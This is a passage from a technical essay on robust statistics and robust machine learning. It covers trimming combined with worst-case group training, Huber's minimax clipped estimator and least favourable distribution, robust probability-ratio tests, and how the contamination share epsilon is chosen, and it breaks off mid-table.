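| COMPAS | 69.3 / 68.8 | 68.5 / 68.2 | 69.4 / 69.1 |
| CelebA | 95.0 / 53.9 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 92.9 / 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 92.0 / 64.6 | 89.1 / 63.9 | 90.5 / 68.0 |

The clearest result is on CelebA, where worst-case training without trimming raised worst-group accuracy by more than 12 points but lowered overall accuracy by 12. Trimming recovered most of that drop and raised worst-group accuracy by almost 6 more points. On COMPAS, all the differences are under 1.5 points. Zhai and colleagues write that trimming consistently improved both accuracies, but in the chi-squared version on CelebA, overall accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.2%, and the worst-group gain, from 67.8% to 68.3%, is well within the margin of error.

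These figures also depend on group labels, which the method is supposed to do without. Zhai and colleagues used validation data with group labels to choose the epsilon, alpha and version of each model that did best in the worst group. They found that choosing without the labels was very hard and left it as an open problem. The best alpha on CelebA was 0.25, but the smallest group makes up only about 0.8% of the data, so setting alpha to the size of that group would have made it far too small.

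If the losses are never negative and their mean square is at most sigma squared, there is also a proven upper bound on the expected loss in the worst group of the clean population. The bound is the larger of three times the CVaR after trimming and (3 sigma/alpha) times the square root of epsilon/(1 - epsilon). For alpha = 0.1 and epsilon = 0.01, the second term is about 3 sigma, so the bound is too loose to be of much use to a lender.

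Kim and colleagues extended the approach to survival analysis, where the outcome is the time until an event such as death. In the usual survival model, the Cox model, one patient's loss depends on all the patients still under observation when that patient's event occurs. Dropping a patient therefore changes the losses of others, so simple trimming does not solve the problem. Their algorithm instead adjusts all the patients' weights step by step, with separate updates to lower the weights of suspected errors and raise those of the worst-off subpopulation.

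In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 90% of the training cases came from a majority group, 8% from a minority and 2% from a contaminating distribution that stood for errors. The test data were 20% minority and contained no errors. Each model's score was the proportion of pairs of patients that it ranked in the right order, so random guessing would score about 0.5. In the worse-off group, the ordinary Cox model scored about 0.55 and the new method with epsilon = 0.05 scored nearly 0.70. Without trimming, the new method's scores fluctuated widely. But in the errors, the relationship between risk factors and survival was the reverse of the majority's and twice as strong, while the minority differed from the majority in only one of two factors. The errors were therefore harder to fit than the minority, as trimming requires.

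On real data with artificial errors added, the gains varied. Among breast cancer patients in the METABRIC dataset, the linear version of the new method scored 0.613 in the worst group, against 0.574 for worst-case training alone and 0.562 for a Cox model made robust to outliers. On FLC, a dataset on blood proteins and survival, the scores were 0.631, 0.626 and 0.611, with standard deviations of nearly 0.04. There, the new method predicted survival probabilities less accurately than the robust Cox model did.

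Huang, Lei and Shi (2026), in *Robust Learning via Nested Distributionally Robust Optimization*, warn that existing methods may mistake unusual but valid examples for harmful outliers. Their own method also has two steps, but the second guards against changes to the inputs, such as rotated images, and not against changes in the mix of cases.

### Guarding against a change that does not reweight the cases

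Trimming and worst-case training conflict because both act on the weights of the hardest cases. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) avoids this conflict by describing the future change as a movement of the inputs instead of a change in the weights. An adversary inspects the clean training data and replaces a fraction epsilon of the cases with anything. The future distribution lies within a Wasserstein-1 distance rho of the clean one, so the inputs may move by up to rho on average while the outcomes stay the same.

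They consider linear models, which predict from a weighted sum of the inputs, and loss functions that are convex and rise by at most zeta for each unit of change in the prediction. Moving a case by a distance d changes its prediction by at most d times the length of the weight vector w, and its loss by at most zeta times that. Since the average distance is at most rho, the expected loss can rise by no more than rho × zeta × the length of w. For common losses such as the absolute error, the worst case reaches this limit, so the worst-case risk is

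expected loss under the clean distribution + rho × zeta × length of w

The second term does not depend on the data. It protects against the future change by penalizing large weights, and it gives no extra influence to hard cases. The first term must still be estimated from spoiled data, which is a standard problem in robust statistics. The algorithm of Li and colleagues fits the model in small steps, each using a robust estimate of a mean. If the inputs have a standard deviation of at most sigma in every direction, the worst-case risk of the fitted model exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times sigma × zeta × √epsilon × the length of the best weight vector. The number of cases required grows slightly faster than the number of inputs, and in proportion to 1/epsilon.

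The square root of epsilon arises because errors can be hard to tell from rare valid cases. Suppose 99% of the values are 0 and 1% are 10 sigma. If the 1% are errors, the clean mean is 0. If they are valid, the mean is 0.1 sigma and the standard deviation is just under sigma, so the assumption about sigma holds either way. The data are identical in both situations, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.05 sigma in one of them. In general, a fraction epsilon of the cases at a distance of sigma/√epsilon shifts the mean by sigma × √epsilon, and more data would not show whether those cases are errors.

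Li and colleagues propose two checks for any method meant to handle both contamination and future change. Without future change, it should reduce to ordinary robust estimation, and without contamination, to ordinary distributionally robust optimisation. They find that the earlier method in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee) fails the first check. It minimises the highest expected loss over one large set of distributions around the contaminated data, which allows for both outliers and small movements. When the allowance for movement goes to zero, the method essentially averages the worst fraction 1 - epsilon of the cases. For the lender's hundred cases with epsilon = 0.05, this drops five easy cases and gives an average loss of (90 + 100)/95 = 2, whereas robust estimation gives 1. Li and colleagues call this the opposite of robust estimation, and think the method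 is better suited to outliers that appear after deployment. They also object that DORO has no proof that its algorithm finds a good solution.

Their own method is narrower in scope and excludes squared error, because a loss that grows faster than linearly has an infinite worst case over a Wasserstein-1 ball. It also offers little protection to the pensioners. If their share of applicants rises from 5% to 50%, almost half of the probability moves to a different kind of applicant, which puts the new distribution outside any small ball. A lender who expects that change still has to decide whether the five files are real.

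### Evidence from outside the losses

The lender can answer that question directly by auditing the five files against the original application forms. Audits also find errors that do not look unusual. In an experiment in *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026), the contaminated cases lay within the normal range of the data, so methods that look for large errors failed. A method that combined audit information with a proxy score for each case recovered the clean distribution almost as well as a benchmark with perfect knowledge. The method's predicted quantiles matched the true ones with an R² of 0.873 (1 is a perfect match), against at most 0.755 for methods that used all the contaminated data.

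A sample from the future conditions can settle whether more such cases are coming. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) use a computer search to choose between optimism and pessimism. Their training procedure has stages for altering the inputs, the labels and the weights of the cases. In each stage the user can assume the best case, which suits errors that training can correct, assume the worst case, which suits a change after deployment, or switch the stage off. The search tries many combinations and keeps the one that does best on validation data.

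One study trained an image classifier on clean photographs and tested it on photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise and blur. Ordinary training had an error rate of 25.1%. The study then used validation images to search for a better combination of training techniques. The selected combination had an error rate of 24.0% when the validation images were clean, 14.8% when they had different kinds of damage from the test images, and 12.2% when they had the same kind. Training with worst-case changes to the inputs alone, with their strength tuned on clean images, had an error rate of 19.5%, but the search on clean images did not select this technique consistently. Changing the weights of the cases made little difference on its own, which makes sense because the damage affected every image and left the mix of subjects unchanged.

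Hanselle and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model that predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. They trained it on judgements of helpfulness and tested it on judgements of harmlessness. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 49.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The combination that did best on further helpfulness judgements had an error rate of 47.4%. When the search could use half of the harmlessness judgements, the error rate on the other half was 32.1%.

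## Deriving the estimator that does best in the worst case

An analyst who regards unusual readings as errors and models them with the contamination neighbourhood still has to choose an estimator. Huber's 1964 paper treats this choice as a game against nature, in which nature picks a distribution F and the statistician's loss is the estimator's variance under F. Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, describe a statistician who plans for every eventuality and so wants the smallest worst-case loss. The solution consists of an estimator for the statistician and a distribution for nature, and Huber gave both explicitly.

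Here the assumed model P is normal with a known standard deviation sigma, and distances are in units of sigma. The function phi is the standard normal density, and Phi(x) is the probability that a standard normal reading falls below x.

### M-estimators and their variance

The mean is the value T that minimises the sum of squared distances to the readings, and the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. Huber generalised both with the M-estimator (M stands for "maximum likelihood type"), which is the T that minimises the sum of rho(x - T) over the readings x, for a chosen function rho. Equivalently, it is the T at which the sum of psi(x - T) is zero, where psi is the derivative of rho.

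The function psi gives the pull of a reading on the estimate T. For the mean, psi(t) = t, so the pull grows without limit in proportion to the reading's distance from T. For the median, psi is +1 for every reading above T and -1 for every reading below it, however far away.

In a large sample T is close to the true value mu, and a straight-line approximation to psi gives T - mu as roughly the average of psi(x - mu) divided by the average of its slope, psi'(x - mu). If F is symmetric about mu and psi treats both sides alike, the numerator averages zero over many samples and its variance is the integral of psi squared, divided by n. With mu set to zero, n times the variance of T therefore approaches

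V(psi, F) = ∫ psi² dF / (∫ psi' dF)²

For the mean, the denominator is 1 and V is the variance of F. For the median, psi jumps at zero and the denominator becomes (2f(0))², where f is the density of F. On exactly normal data V is then 1.571, which is why the median needs 57% more readings than the mean.

Huber used this large-sample variance as the payoff because the actual variance has no upper limit for any estimator whose value always lies between the smallest and largest readings. With fifty readings and epsilon = 0.05, there is a minute chance that most of the readings are bad. If nature puts the bad readings far enough out, that chance alone makes the actual variance arbitrarily large.

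### The least favourable distribution

Suppose nature has already committed to some F with density f. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that no psi can bring V below 1/I(F), where

I(F) = ∫ (f'/f)² f dx

is the Fisher information, a measure of how much one reading reveals about the centre of the distribution. The choice psi = -f'/f, which gives the maximum likelihood estimator for F, reaches the bound. Nature's best move is therefore the member of the neighbourhood with the least Fisher information.

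The quantity -f'/f is the steepness of the logarithm of the density. For the normal it equals x, so it is largest in the tails, and a distant reading from an exactly normal distribution is strong evidence about the centre. Nature has to keep at least 1 - epsilon times the normal density everywhere and has a probability of epsilon to add. It reduces the information most by adding probability in the tails until the steepness there stops growing. The resulting density is

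- f0(x) = (1 - epsilon) phi(x) for x between -k and k
- f0(x) = (1 - epsilon) phi(k) exp(-k(|x| - k)) outside

The centre is normal and the tails are exponential, with a steepness of exactly k. Since the total probability must be 1, k has to satisfy

2 phi(k)/k - 2 Phi(-k) = epsilon/(1 - epsilon)

The best score function against f0 is psi0 = -f0'/f0, which equals x between -k and k, as in the normal model, and stays at -k below that range and k above it. The corresponding rho is quadratic within that range and linear outside it. The estimator approaches the mean as k grows and the median as k shrinks to zero.

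It remains to check that nature cannot do better against psi0 by moving to some other F. Because psi0 never exceeds k in size, each contaminating reading adds at most k² to the integral in the numerator of V. Because psi0 never slopes downwards, contamination cannot reduce the denominator below its contribution from P. Hence, for every symmetric contaminating distribution Q,

V(psi0, F) ≤ [(1 - epsilon) ∫ psi0² dP + epsilon k²] / [(1 - epsilon) ∫ psi0' dP]²

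with equality whenever Q lies entirely outside the interval from -k to k, as it does in f0. So neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and the clipped psi is minimax. The *Short course on robust statistics* proves the same result for any symmetric assumed density whose logarithm is concave, with a few smoothness conditions.

There is a more direct route that never mentions nature's strategy. The lecture notes *Optimally Bounding the GES (Hampel's Problem)* (2015) show that for any psi that never slopes downwards, the worst-case variance is

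V(psi, P)/(1 - epsilon) + gamma² epsilon/(1 - epsilon)²

where gamma is Hampel's gross-error sensitivity, the largest effect of one added reading, multiplied by n. The first term rewards efficiency on normal data, for which the best psi is a straight line. The second penalises the height that psi reaches. Among all functions below a given height, the one closest to a straight line follows the line up to that height and then runs flat. The notes conclude that Huber's problem and Hampel's, which minimises the variance at P subject to a limit on gamma, have the same family of solutions. They prefer Hampel's version and call Huber's "just a nice mathematical elaboration". That is harsh, but the equivalence does give a statistician a reason to clip without believing that nature is playing against anybody.

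### The solution for epsilon = 0.05

For epsilon = 0.05 the right-hand side of the equation for k is 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526. At k = 1.40 the left-hand side is 0.2139 - 0.1615 = 0.0524, which is slightly too small, and the exact solution is k = 1.398.

Under the normal model, a reading falls between -k and k with probability 0.838, which is also the average slope of psi0, and the average of psi0² is 0.735. The worst-case variance is then

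(0.95 × 0.735 + 0.05 × 1.956) / (0.95 × 0.838)² = 0.796/0.634 = 1.256

where 1.956 is k². On exactly normal data the variance is 0.735/0.838² = 1.047. The mean has a variance of 1 on such data, so the statistician pays a premium of less than 5%. In exchange, the variance can never exceed 1.256 for any symmetric contamination of up to 5%, while for the mean there is no upper limit.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of epsilon. The last column is the median's worst case, which is 1.571/(1 - epsilon)².

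| epsilon | k | Clipped estimator, exactly normal data | Clipped estimator, worst case | Median, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.945 | 1.012 | 1.065 | 1.603 |
| 0.05 | 1.398 | 1.047 | 1.256 | 1.740 |
| 0.10 | 1.140 | 1.081 | 1.490 | 1.939 |
| 0.20 | 0.862 | 1.139 | 2.046 | 2.454 |

The gain under a given contamination is usually smaller than the difference between 1.256 and infinity. If 5% of the readings have three times the standard deviation of the others, as in Tukey's example, the variance is 1.40 for the mean and 1.17 for the clipped estimator.

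Suppose the laboratory's sigma is 0.2 grams, so the clipping point is 0.28 grams, and five weighings give 9.8, 10.0, 10.1, 10.3 and 14.0. The mean is 10.84, and the clipped estimate is 10.13. At 10.13, the first reading pulls the estimate down by the maximum of 0.28, the last pulls it up by the same amount, and the pulls of the middle three cancel out. Changing 14.0 to 1,400 would leave the estimate at 10.13. The last reading still counts as being high by at least 0.28 grams, so removing it would lower the estimate to about 10.05.

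The method also applies to regression models, but the guarantee weakens when there are few observations per coefficient. With m observations per coefficient, Donoho and Montanari found a worst-case variance of 1/(I(F0) - 1/m) per coefficient, where I(F0) is the Fisher information of the least favourable distribution. For epsilon = 0.05, this information is 1/1.256 = 0.796. The worst-case variance is therefore close to 1.256 when m is very large, but rises to 1.68 with five observations per coefficient, which crystallographers once recommended to Huber as a minimum, and to 3.38 with two.

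With two observations per coefficient, the worst case also becomes infinite at epsilon = 0.192, whereas for a single quantity it stays finite at any epsilon below 1. Donoho and Montanari simulated 500 observations and 250 coefficients, with the contaminating errors placed at plus or minus some distance. When they increased that distance from 5 to 100, the standard error stayed at about 1.85 with 5% contamination but rose from 3.5 to 37.9 with 18.75%. These results assume normally distributed explanatory variables and cover only estimators of Huber's clipped form.

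### The contamination that nature picks

Subtracting 0.95 times the normal density from f0 and dividing by 0.05 gives the contaminating distribution itself. Its density is zero between -k and k, and outside it is

19 [phi(k) exp(-k(|x| - k)) - phi(x)]

The density of the bad readings rises from zero at 1.4 sigma from the true value, peaks at about 2.5 sigma on each side and then decays exponentially. Half of the bad readings lie within 2.8 sigma, 2.6% lie beyond 5 sigma, and about 24 in a million lie beyond 10. A thousand readings from f0 as a whole would include, on average, about 22 beyond 3 sigma and one or two beyond 5. A normal distribution would give fewer than 3 beyond 3 sigma.

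Huber had expected f0 to have much heavier tails. They are moderate because nature has to choose the distribution that does the most damage even when the statistician switches to the best estimator for it. Against the clipped estimator alone, putting 5% of readings at plus or minus 1,000 sigma does exactly as much damage as f0, because clipping gives every reading beyond k the same influence. But a statistician who knew that nature had done this could discard everything beyond 500 sigma and average the rest, for a variance of 1/0.95 = 1.053. No estimator can separate bad readings at 2.5 sigma from the good ones there.

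The least favourable distribution, f0, is thus the hardest for the best estimator, but it need not be the worst for others. The mean has a variance of 1.41 under f0, which is poor but not extreme, while other distributions in the neighbourhood can make its variance arbitrarily large.

In this problem, then, the unspecified change has a definite worst form, which an analyst can plot and compare with the laboratory's past errors to see whether real errors look like it. The form depends on the assumed model as well as on epsilon. Collins and Wiens (1985), in *Minimax Variance M-Estimators in ε-Contamination Models*, dropped the condition that the assumed density has a concave logarithm, which t-distributions, for example, do not satisfy. In some of their examples the worst contamination occupies only a band on either side of the centre, and in others it occupies an infinite series of separate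 intervals.

### Contamination on one side

All the variances so far assume that Q is symmetric. When Q is asymmetric, V describes only the scatter around a biased value. *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024) points out that the lower bound from Fisher information also ignores the bias that corrupted data make inevitable.

The bias is largest when the entire 5% contamination lies far out on one side. Those readings pull with total strength 0.05k, and the estimate moves until the good readings balance them. The clipped estimator with k = 1.398 then has a bias of 0.088 sigma. The median's largest bias is 0.066 sigma, compared with 0.052 sigma at epsilon = 0.04.

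No estimator can guarantee a smaller bias than the median's. The proof in the *Short course on robust statistics* uses only one distribution and a shifted copy of it. The distribution's density is 0.95 times the normal density centred at 0 up to the point 0.066, and 0.95 times the normal density centred at 0.132 beyond it. It is symmetric about 0.066 and has total probability 1. It is also a 5% contamination of both normals, because on each side it equals 0.95 times one of them and exceeds 0.95 times the other. If readings follow this distribution, the true value could be 0 or 0.132, and any estimate is off by at least 0.066 in one of the two cases, however many readings there are.

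The minimax estimator is therefore the clipped estimator for variance and the median for bias, and the choice between them depends on the sample size. With fifty readings, the clipped estimator's standard error is about 0.16 sigma, well above the largest bias of either estimator. The sum of the worst-case variance and the squared largest bias is smaller for the clipped estimator up to roughly 150 readings and smaller for the median beyond that.

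Ignoring the bias makes confidence intervals unreliable. Fraiman and colleagues generated 10,000 normal samples for each of several sizes, moved a fraction of the readings to 4 sigma, and computed the usual 95% interval from a clipped estimator with k = 1.345. With 10% contamination, the intervals contained the true value in 91% of samples of 20 readings, 67% of samples of 100 and 39% of samples of 200, because larger samples shortened the intervals without removing the bias.

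To fix this, they choose the clipping point and the interval's length together, so that the interval covers the true value in at least 95% of large samples for any contamination of size epsilon. For epsilon = 0.05, the best clipping point falls from 1.16 with 20 readings to 0.84 with 100 and 0.55 with 500, which brings the estimator closer to the median. With 500 readings, the interval extends 0.157 sigma on each side of the estimate, compared with 0.088 sigma for the mean on exactly normal data. It would never shrink below 0.066 sigma, however many readings there are.

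Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, build an interval from every candidate value for which a corrupted version of the model, within a given total variation distance, could plausibly have produced the data. For models with a concave log density, this interval is never wider than one based on Huber's estimator. The two can be equally wide in the worst case, but theirs is shorter when that case doesn't arise. Their construction can discount outliers only because it assumes a model that rarely produces them. If the clean distribution could be anything, an extreme reading could be genuine, and the same construction gives extreme readings more weight, as worst-case training does.

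Another response to one-sided errors is to let psi return to zero, so that very distant readings have no effect on the estimate. Collins (1976), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter in the Presence of Asymmetry*, found the minimax psi of this type for a model in which only the centre of the distribution is approximately normal. This psi is linear up to some point, then turns back and reaches zero at a cut-off c.

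*On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025) compares such estimators with Huber's when a fixed share of the readings are outliers on one side. The median and Huber's clipped estimator do not converge to the true value. Tukey's estimator, whose psi also returns to zero, does converge, provided the outliers lie ever further out as the sample grows. This condition excludes the moderate contamination in the worst case above. With the usual cut-off of 4.685, bad readings at about 2.1 sigma give Tukey's estimator a bias of 0.093 sigma, slightly more than the clipped estimator's maximum.

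If sigma is unknown, it must be estimated too. The standard robust estimate is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the readings from their own median, rescaled to equal sigma on normal data. Klooster and Nielsen show that it generally does not converge to sigma under contamination. If 5% of the readings lie far out, split between the two sides, it converges to a value about 6% too high. This hardly affects the estimate of the weight, but the analyst cannot correct the error without knowing epsilon and where the bad readings lie. A laboratory can avoid much of the problem by estimating sigma from repeated weighings of a reference object under close supervision.

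### Tests between two hypotheses

Huber's theory of tests, which he published a year after his theory of estimation, does not rely on symmetry. Suppose the analyst wants to decide whether readings come from a distribution P0 or from P1, with densities p0 and p1. The classical method multiplies the ratios p1(x)/p0(x) for all the readings, and a large product favours P1. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, objected that a single ratio close to zero or infinity can override all the others.

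Let P0 be the standard normal distribution and P1 the same distribution shifted up by 1. The likelihood ratio of P1 to P0 at a reading x is exp(x - 0.5). For nineteen readings of 0, the ratios multiply to exp(-9.5), which is strong evidence for P0. A twentieth reading of 10 contributes a factor of exp(9.5), which brings the product back to 1.

Huber's solution was to clip each ratio at a lower limit c' and an upper limit c''. The limits come from a least favourable pair, which consists of the two distributions, one from the contamination neighbourhood of P0 and one from that of P1, that are hardest to tell apart. The ratio of their densities is exactly the clipped ratio. A test based on this ratio is most likely to make either kind of mistake (rejecting P0 when it holds, or accepting it when P1 holds) under this pair, so the error probabilities for the pair are upper bounds for the entire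 neighbourhoods. The *Short course on robust statistics* notes that this result holds for any sample size, unlike the result for the large-sample variance.

In the example, with epsilon = 0.05, the limits are 0.387 and 2.59. The twentieth reading then multiplies the evidence by at most 2.59, and the final product is about 1 to 5,000, still strongly in favour of P0.

Huber did not explain how to set the rejection threshold for a chosen error rate, but Saha and Ramdas (2024) do so in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*. Under every distribution in the neighbourhood of P0, each clipped ratio has an average of at most 1. The running product of these ratios is therefore like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a game that is never favourable. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. An analyst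 who rejects P0 as soon as the product reaches 20 therefore makes a false rejection with probability at most 5%, even if they check after each reading and stop whenever they like.

Protecting against contamination loses more efficiency here than in estimation. If the readings are clean draws from P1, the logarithm of the unclipped product grows by 0.5 per reading on average, so it reaches log 20, or 3.0, after about 6 readings. The logarithm of the clipped product grows by 0.32 per reading and takes about 9 readings. Under the least favourable contamination of P1, it grows by 0.26 and takes about 12.

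Saha and Ramdas also extend the test to composite hypotheses, such as "the weight is at most 10 grams", which contain many distributions. They look for the member of the contaminated null hypothesis that is closest to the alternative in Kullback-Leibler divergence and build the ratio from it. The error guarantee needs no conditions on the two hypotheses. It also holds if the contamination of each reading depends on the earlier ones, as long as each reading's distribution, given the past, stays within total variation distance epsilon of the null. The drifting balance, whose errors depend on one another, could satisfy this condition if the drift were small enough.

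A least favourable pair optimises the test for the hardest alternative, which may not be the true one. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs*, instead use a test that estimates the alternative as the readings arrive. Their theory covers readings that fall into a fixed number of categories, d. The null hypothesis contains every distribution within a total variation distance epsilon of P, and the alternative contains all others. Before each reading, the algorithm estimates the true distribution from the earlier readings. It then clips the ratio of this estimate to P so that the ratio's average is at most 1 under every distribution in the null. Over n readings, the test's log evidence is on average lower than that of a test using the true distribution from the start, by at most order d log n.

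Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin's probability of heads is between 0.45 and 0.55, and the worst-case test assumes an alternative of at least 0.6. Its least favourable pair is 0.55 and 0.6. If the true probability is 0.8, the test reaches a product of 20 after about 65 tosses, whereas a test designed for 0.8 would need about 22. The adaptive test needs extra tosses to learn the probability, and its guarantee is roughly 50 tosses. For an error rate of one in a million instead of one in twenty, the worst-case test needs about 300 tosses and the adaptive one about 135.

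## Setting epsilon and checking it against data

The clipping points, worst-case variances and test limits described above depend on epsilon, which the analyst must choose. How to choose it depends on what the analyst takes it to mean, and statisticians have given it several meanings.

### What epsilon can stand for

Epsilon is literally the share of observations that are bad. A laboratory that checks 200 records against the original notes and finds six copying errors can roughly estimate it at 3%. The share depends on which records one counts. *A Conversation with Peter Huber* (Buja and Künsch, 2008) records Huber's account of the 1950 US census, in which two researchers noticed some widowers aged 14 to 16. A few thousand punch cards had probably been punched one column out of place, which turned a 42-year-old head of household into a 14-year-old widower. These errors were a negligible share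 of a census of about 150 million people, but they may have outnumbered the real cases among teenage widowers. Huber concluded that clusters of bad data need investigating because they very often have a meaning.

Epsilon can also be a convenient way to describe slightly long tails, as Huber and Ronchetti suggested. The t-distributions that Jeffreys fitted to careful observations are an example. The t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom is exactly a contamination of the standard normal with epsilon = 0.053, and the one with five degrees of freedom is a contamination with epsilon = 0.092. (The density ratio is lowest one standard deviation from the centre.)

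Imprecise probability represents a belief by a set of distributions instead of a single one. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* mentions that, in this field, epsilon can be interpreted as the probability that the source of information is unreliable. With probability 1 - epsilon the source is sound, and otherwise the analyst knows nothing.

For a single reading, all three meanings lead to the same formula, but for fifty readings they differ. If each reading has its own 5% chance of being bad, the laboratory should expect two or three bad ones, and the clipped estimator limits their effect. If the balance itself has a 5% chance of being faulty, the fifty readings are probably all sound but may all be worthless. Huber's worst-case variance assumes that the readings are contaminated independently, so it does not cover a faulty balance.

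### The evidence for 1% to 10%

Textbooks and applied work usually put epsilon between 0.01 and 0.1. Hampel collected much of the early evidence for this range:

| Data | Reported share of gross errors |
|---|---|
| Engineering data (Paul Olmstead) | about 10% |
| Industrial data (Cuthbert Daniel) | from under 1% to 20% |
| Medical data in one clinic, spot check (A. J. Porth) | 8% to 12% |
| Readings of seismograms by different stations (Freedman) | 5% certain, 2% more suspected |

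He concluded that data sets usually seemed to contain 5% to 10% wrong values. Daniel also mentioned, as a rarity, a set of about 3,000 points in which he could find nothing wrong.

This evidence is thin. Hampel took the engineering figure from Tukey, who was quoting Olmstead, and the clinic's figure from a remark at a meeting. All of it dates from before 1973. The shares include only recognised errors, so they leave out wrong values that look ordinary. They also don't reflect the size of the errors, which matters because a misread last digit does much less harm than a misplaced decimal point.

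Many analysts never choose epsilon explicitly. Klooster and Nielsen describe an approach that lets the contaminated share shrink towards zero, so that the analyst can use the theory for clean normal data and choose the clipping point k for its efficiency there. The common choice k = 1.345 gives 95% efficiency. By Huber's equation for k, it is also minimax for epsilon = 0.058, and k = 1.5, which Hampel gives as an example, is minimax for epsilon = 0.038.

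For estimating a single quantity, the exact choice of epsilon matters little. If an analyst sets epsilon to 0.05 and clips at 1.398 sigma, but the true share is 0.10, the worst-case variance is 1.507, compared with 1.490 for the clipping point designed for 0.10. If the true share is 0.01, the figures are 1.086 and 1.065. Misjudging epsilon by a factor of two or even five therefore raises the worst-case variance by only 1% to 2%. The variance bound that the analyst can guarantee depends much more on the true share, rising from 1.086 at 1% contamination to 1.507 at 10%. Sample size matters too. Huber remarked in the interview that 1% contamination is a very different problem with 10 observations than with 1,000, which would contain about ten bad ones.

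### What the data reveal about epsilon

Suppose first that the analyst knows P exactly and has unlimited data, so that F is known too. Epsilon still has no unique value. If F is a mixture with epsilon = 0.02 and contaminating distribution Q, it is also a mixture with epsilon = 0.05, whose contaminating distribution is 60% P and 40% Q. The same step works for any larger epsilon, because the analyst can count some draws from P as contamination.

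F and P determine only the smallest possible epsilon, which is 1 minus the lowest ratio of F's density to P's. It can be well below the actual share of bad readings. In Tukey's mixture with 10% of readings from the wider normal, the ratio is lowest at the centre, where it is 0.9 + 0.1/3 = 0.933, so the smallest epsilon is 0.067. A third of the bad readings can't be distinguished from good ones, because the wider normal curve contains a copy of P scaled down to a third.

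With a finite sample, even this minimum is hard to estimate. Suppose the bad readings all lie above the true value but within the ordinary range. At epsilon = 0.05, the share of readings below the true value falls from 50% to 47.5%. The standard error of this share is 0.5/√n, so the laboratory would need about 1,600 readings for the gap to reach two standard errors. It would also have to know the true value.

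In practice the analyst has to estimate P too, and then the data no longer set a minimum for epsilon. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 is also a 10% contamination of a normal with a standard deviation of 0.9, because the ratio of the first density to the second is 0.9 at the centre and grows towards the tails. An analyst who does not know sigma therefore cannot tell a clean instrument with sigma = 1 (epsilon = 0) from one with sigma = 0.9 contaminated in this way (epsilon = 0.10), however many readings there are. The data do not determine the location either, since the distribution in the earlier argument about bias was a 5% contamination of each of two normals with different centres.

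Klooster and Nielsen point out that the large-sample distribution of an M-estimator depends on both epsilon and Q, so the analyst has to model the contamination to get a valid confidence interval. They write that common practice is to use the theory for uncontaminated normal data anyway.

### Methods that do not need epsilon

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, accept that nobody can estimate epsilon when Q is unspecified, and look for procedures that don't require its value. They object to Huber's clipped test because its limits c' and c'' depend on epsilon.

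Their own test, which goes back to work by Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi on estimating densities, uses only one event. To choose between P0 and P1, the analyst takes the set A of values where P0 has the higher density, finds the proportion of readings that fall in A, and picks the distribution that gives A a probability closer to that proportion. For the standard normal and the same curve shifted up by 1, A contains everything below 0.5. Its probability is 0.691 under P0 and 0.309 under P1, so the test chooses P0 if more than half of the readings are below 0.5. Only the side of 0.5 on which a reading falls matters, so an outlier of 10 has the same effect as one of 10,000.

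Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case probabilities of the two kinds of error add up to at most

4 exp(-n(TV - 2 epsilon)²/2)

where TV is the total variation distance between P0 and P1 and has to exceed 2 epsilon. In the example TV is 0.383. The number of readings needed to push this bound below 5% is

| True epsilon | Readings needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 110 |
| 0.10 | 262 |
| 0.15 | 1,275 |

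The analyst runs the same test in every row, but the number of readings needed depends on epsilon. The analyst cannot tell from the data which row applies. When epsilon is above about 0.19, the bound gives no protection.

Chen and colleagues turn the test into an estimator by covering the possible parameter values with a finite grid of candidates, testing every pair, and choosing the candidate that wins most often. For a wide class of problems, the estimator's squared error in total variation distance is of the best possible order, which is the larger of epsilon squared and the usual squared error for clean data. For example, if a density is about as smooth as a function with one derivative, the sample can contain on the order of n to the power 2/3 outliers without worsening the rate of convergence.

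With an estimator that adapts to epsilon, an analyst avoids the risk of bad tuning and does as well, up to a constant factor, as someone who knew epsilon. But an error of order epsilon remains however large the sample is, and the analyst still cannot quantify it.

### A small error in epsilon can be expensive

When the task is to test one distribution against another, the required sample size can depend on epsilon much more sharply than the variance of a clipped estimator does. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, show this with readings that take only the values 1, 2 and 3, and a small number a:

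| Value | Probability under P0 | Probability under P1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 - 10a |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 + 8a |
| 3 | 0 | 2a |

In clean data a single 3 proves that P1 is true, and if P1 is true, one appears after about 1/(2a) readings. Contamination can add 3s to the readings from P0. When epsilon reaches 2a/(1 + 2a), 3s can be equally common under both hypotheses, so a 3 gives no evidence for either. The analyst then has to rely on the slight differences in how often 1 and 2 occur, which takes on the order of 1/a² readings. If epsilon is lower by just a^(1+t), for some t between 0 and 1/2, the 3s still give some evidence, and the analyst needs only on the order of 1/a^(1+2t) readings. As a shrinks, the two values of epsilon differ by a negligible fraction, while the ratio of the sample sizes grows without limit.

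The required number of readings is within a constant factor of the reciprocal of the squared Hellinger distance between the least favourable pair. The squared Hellinger distance is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The next table gives this reciprocal for three sizes of a. Each column heading is the level of epsilon that hides value 3.

| Actual epsilon, as a share of the hiding level | Hiding level 1% | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
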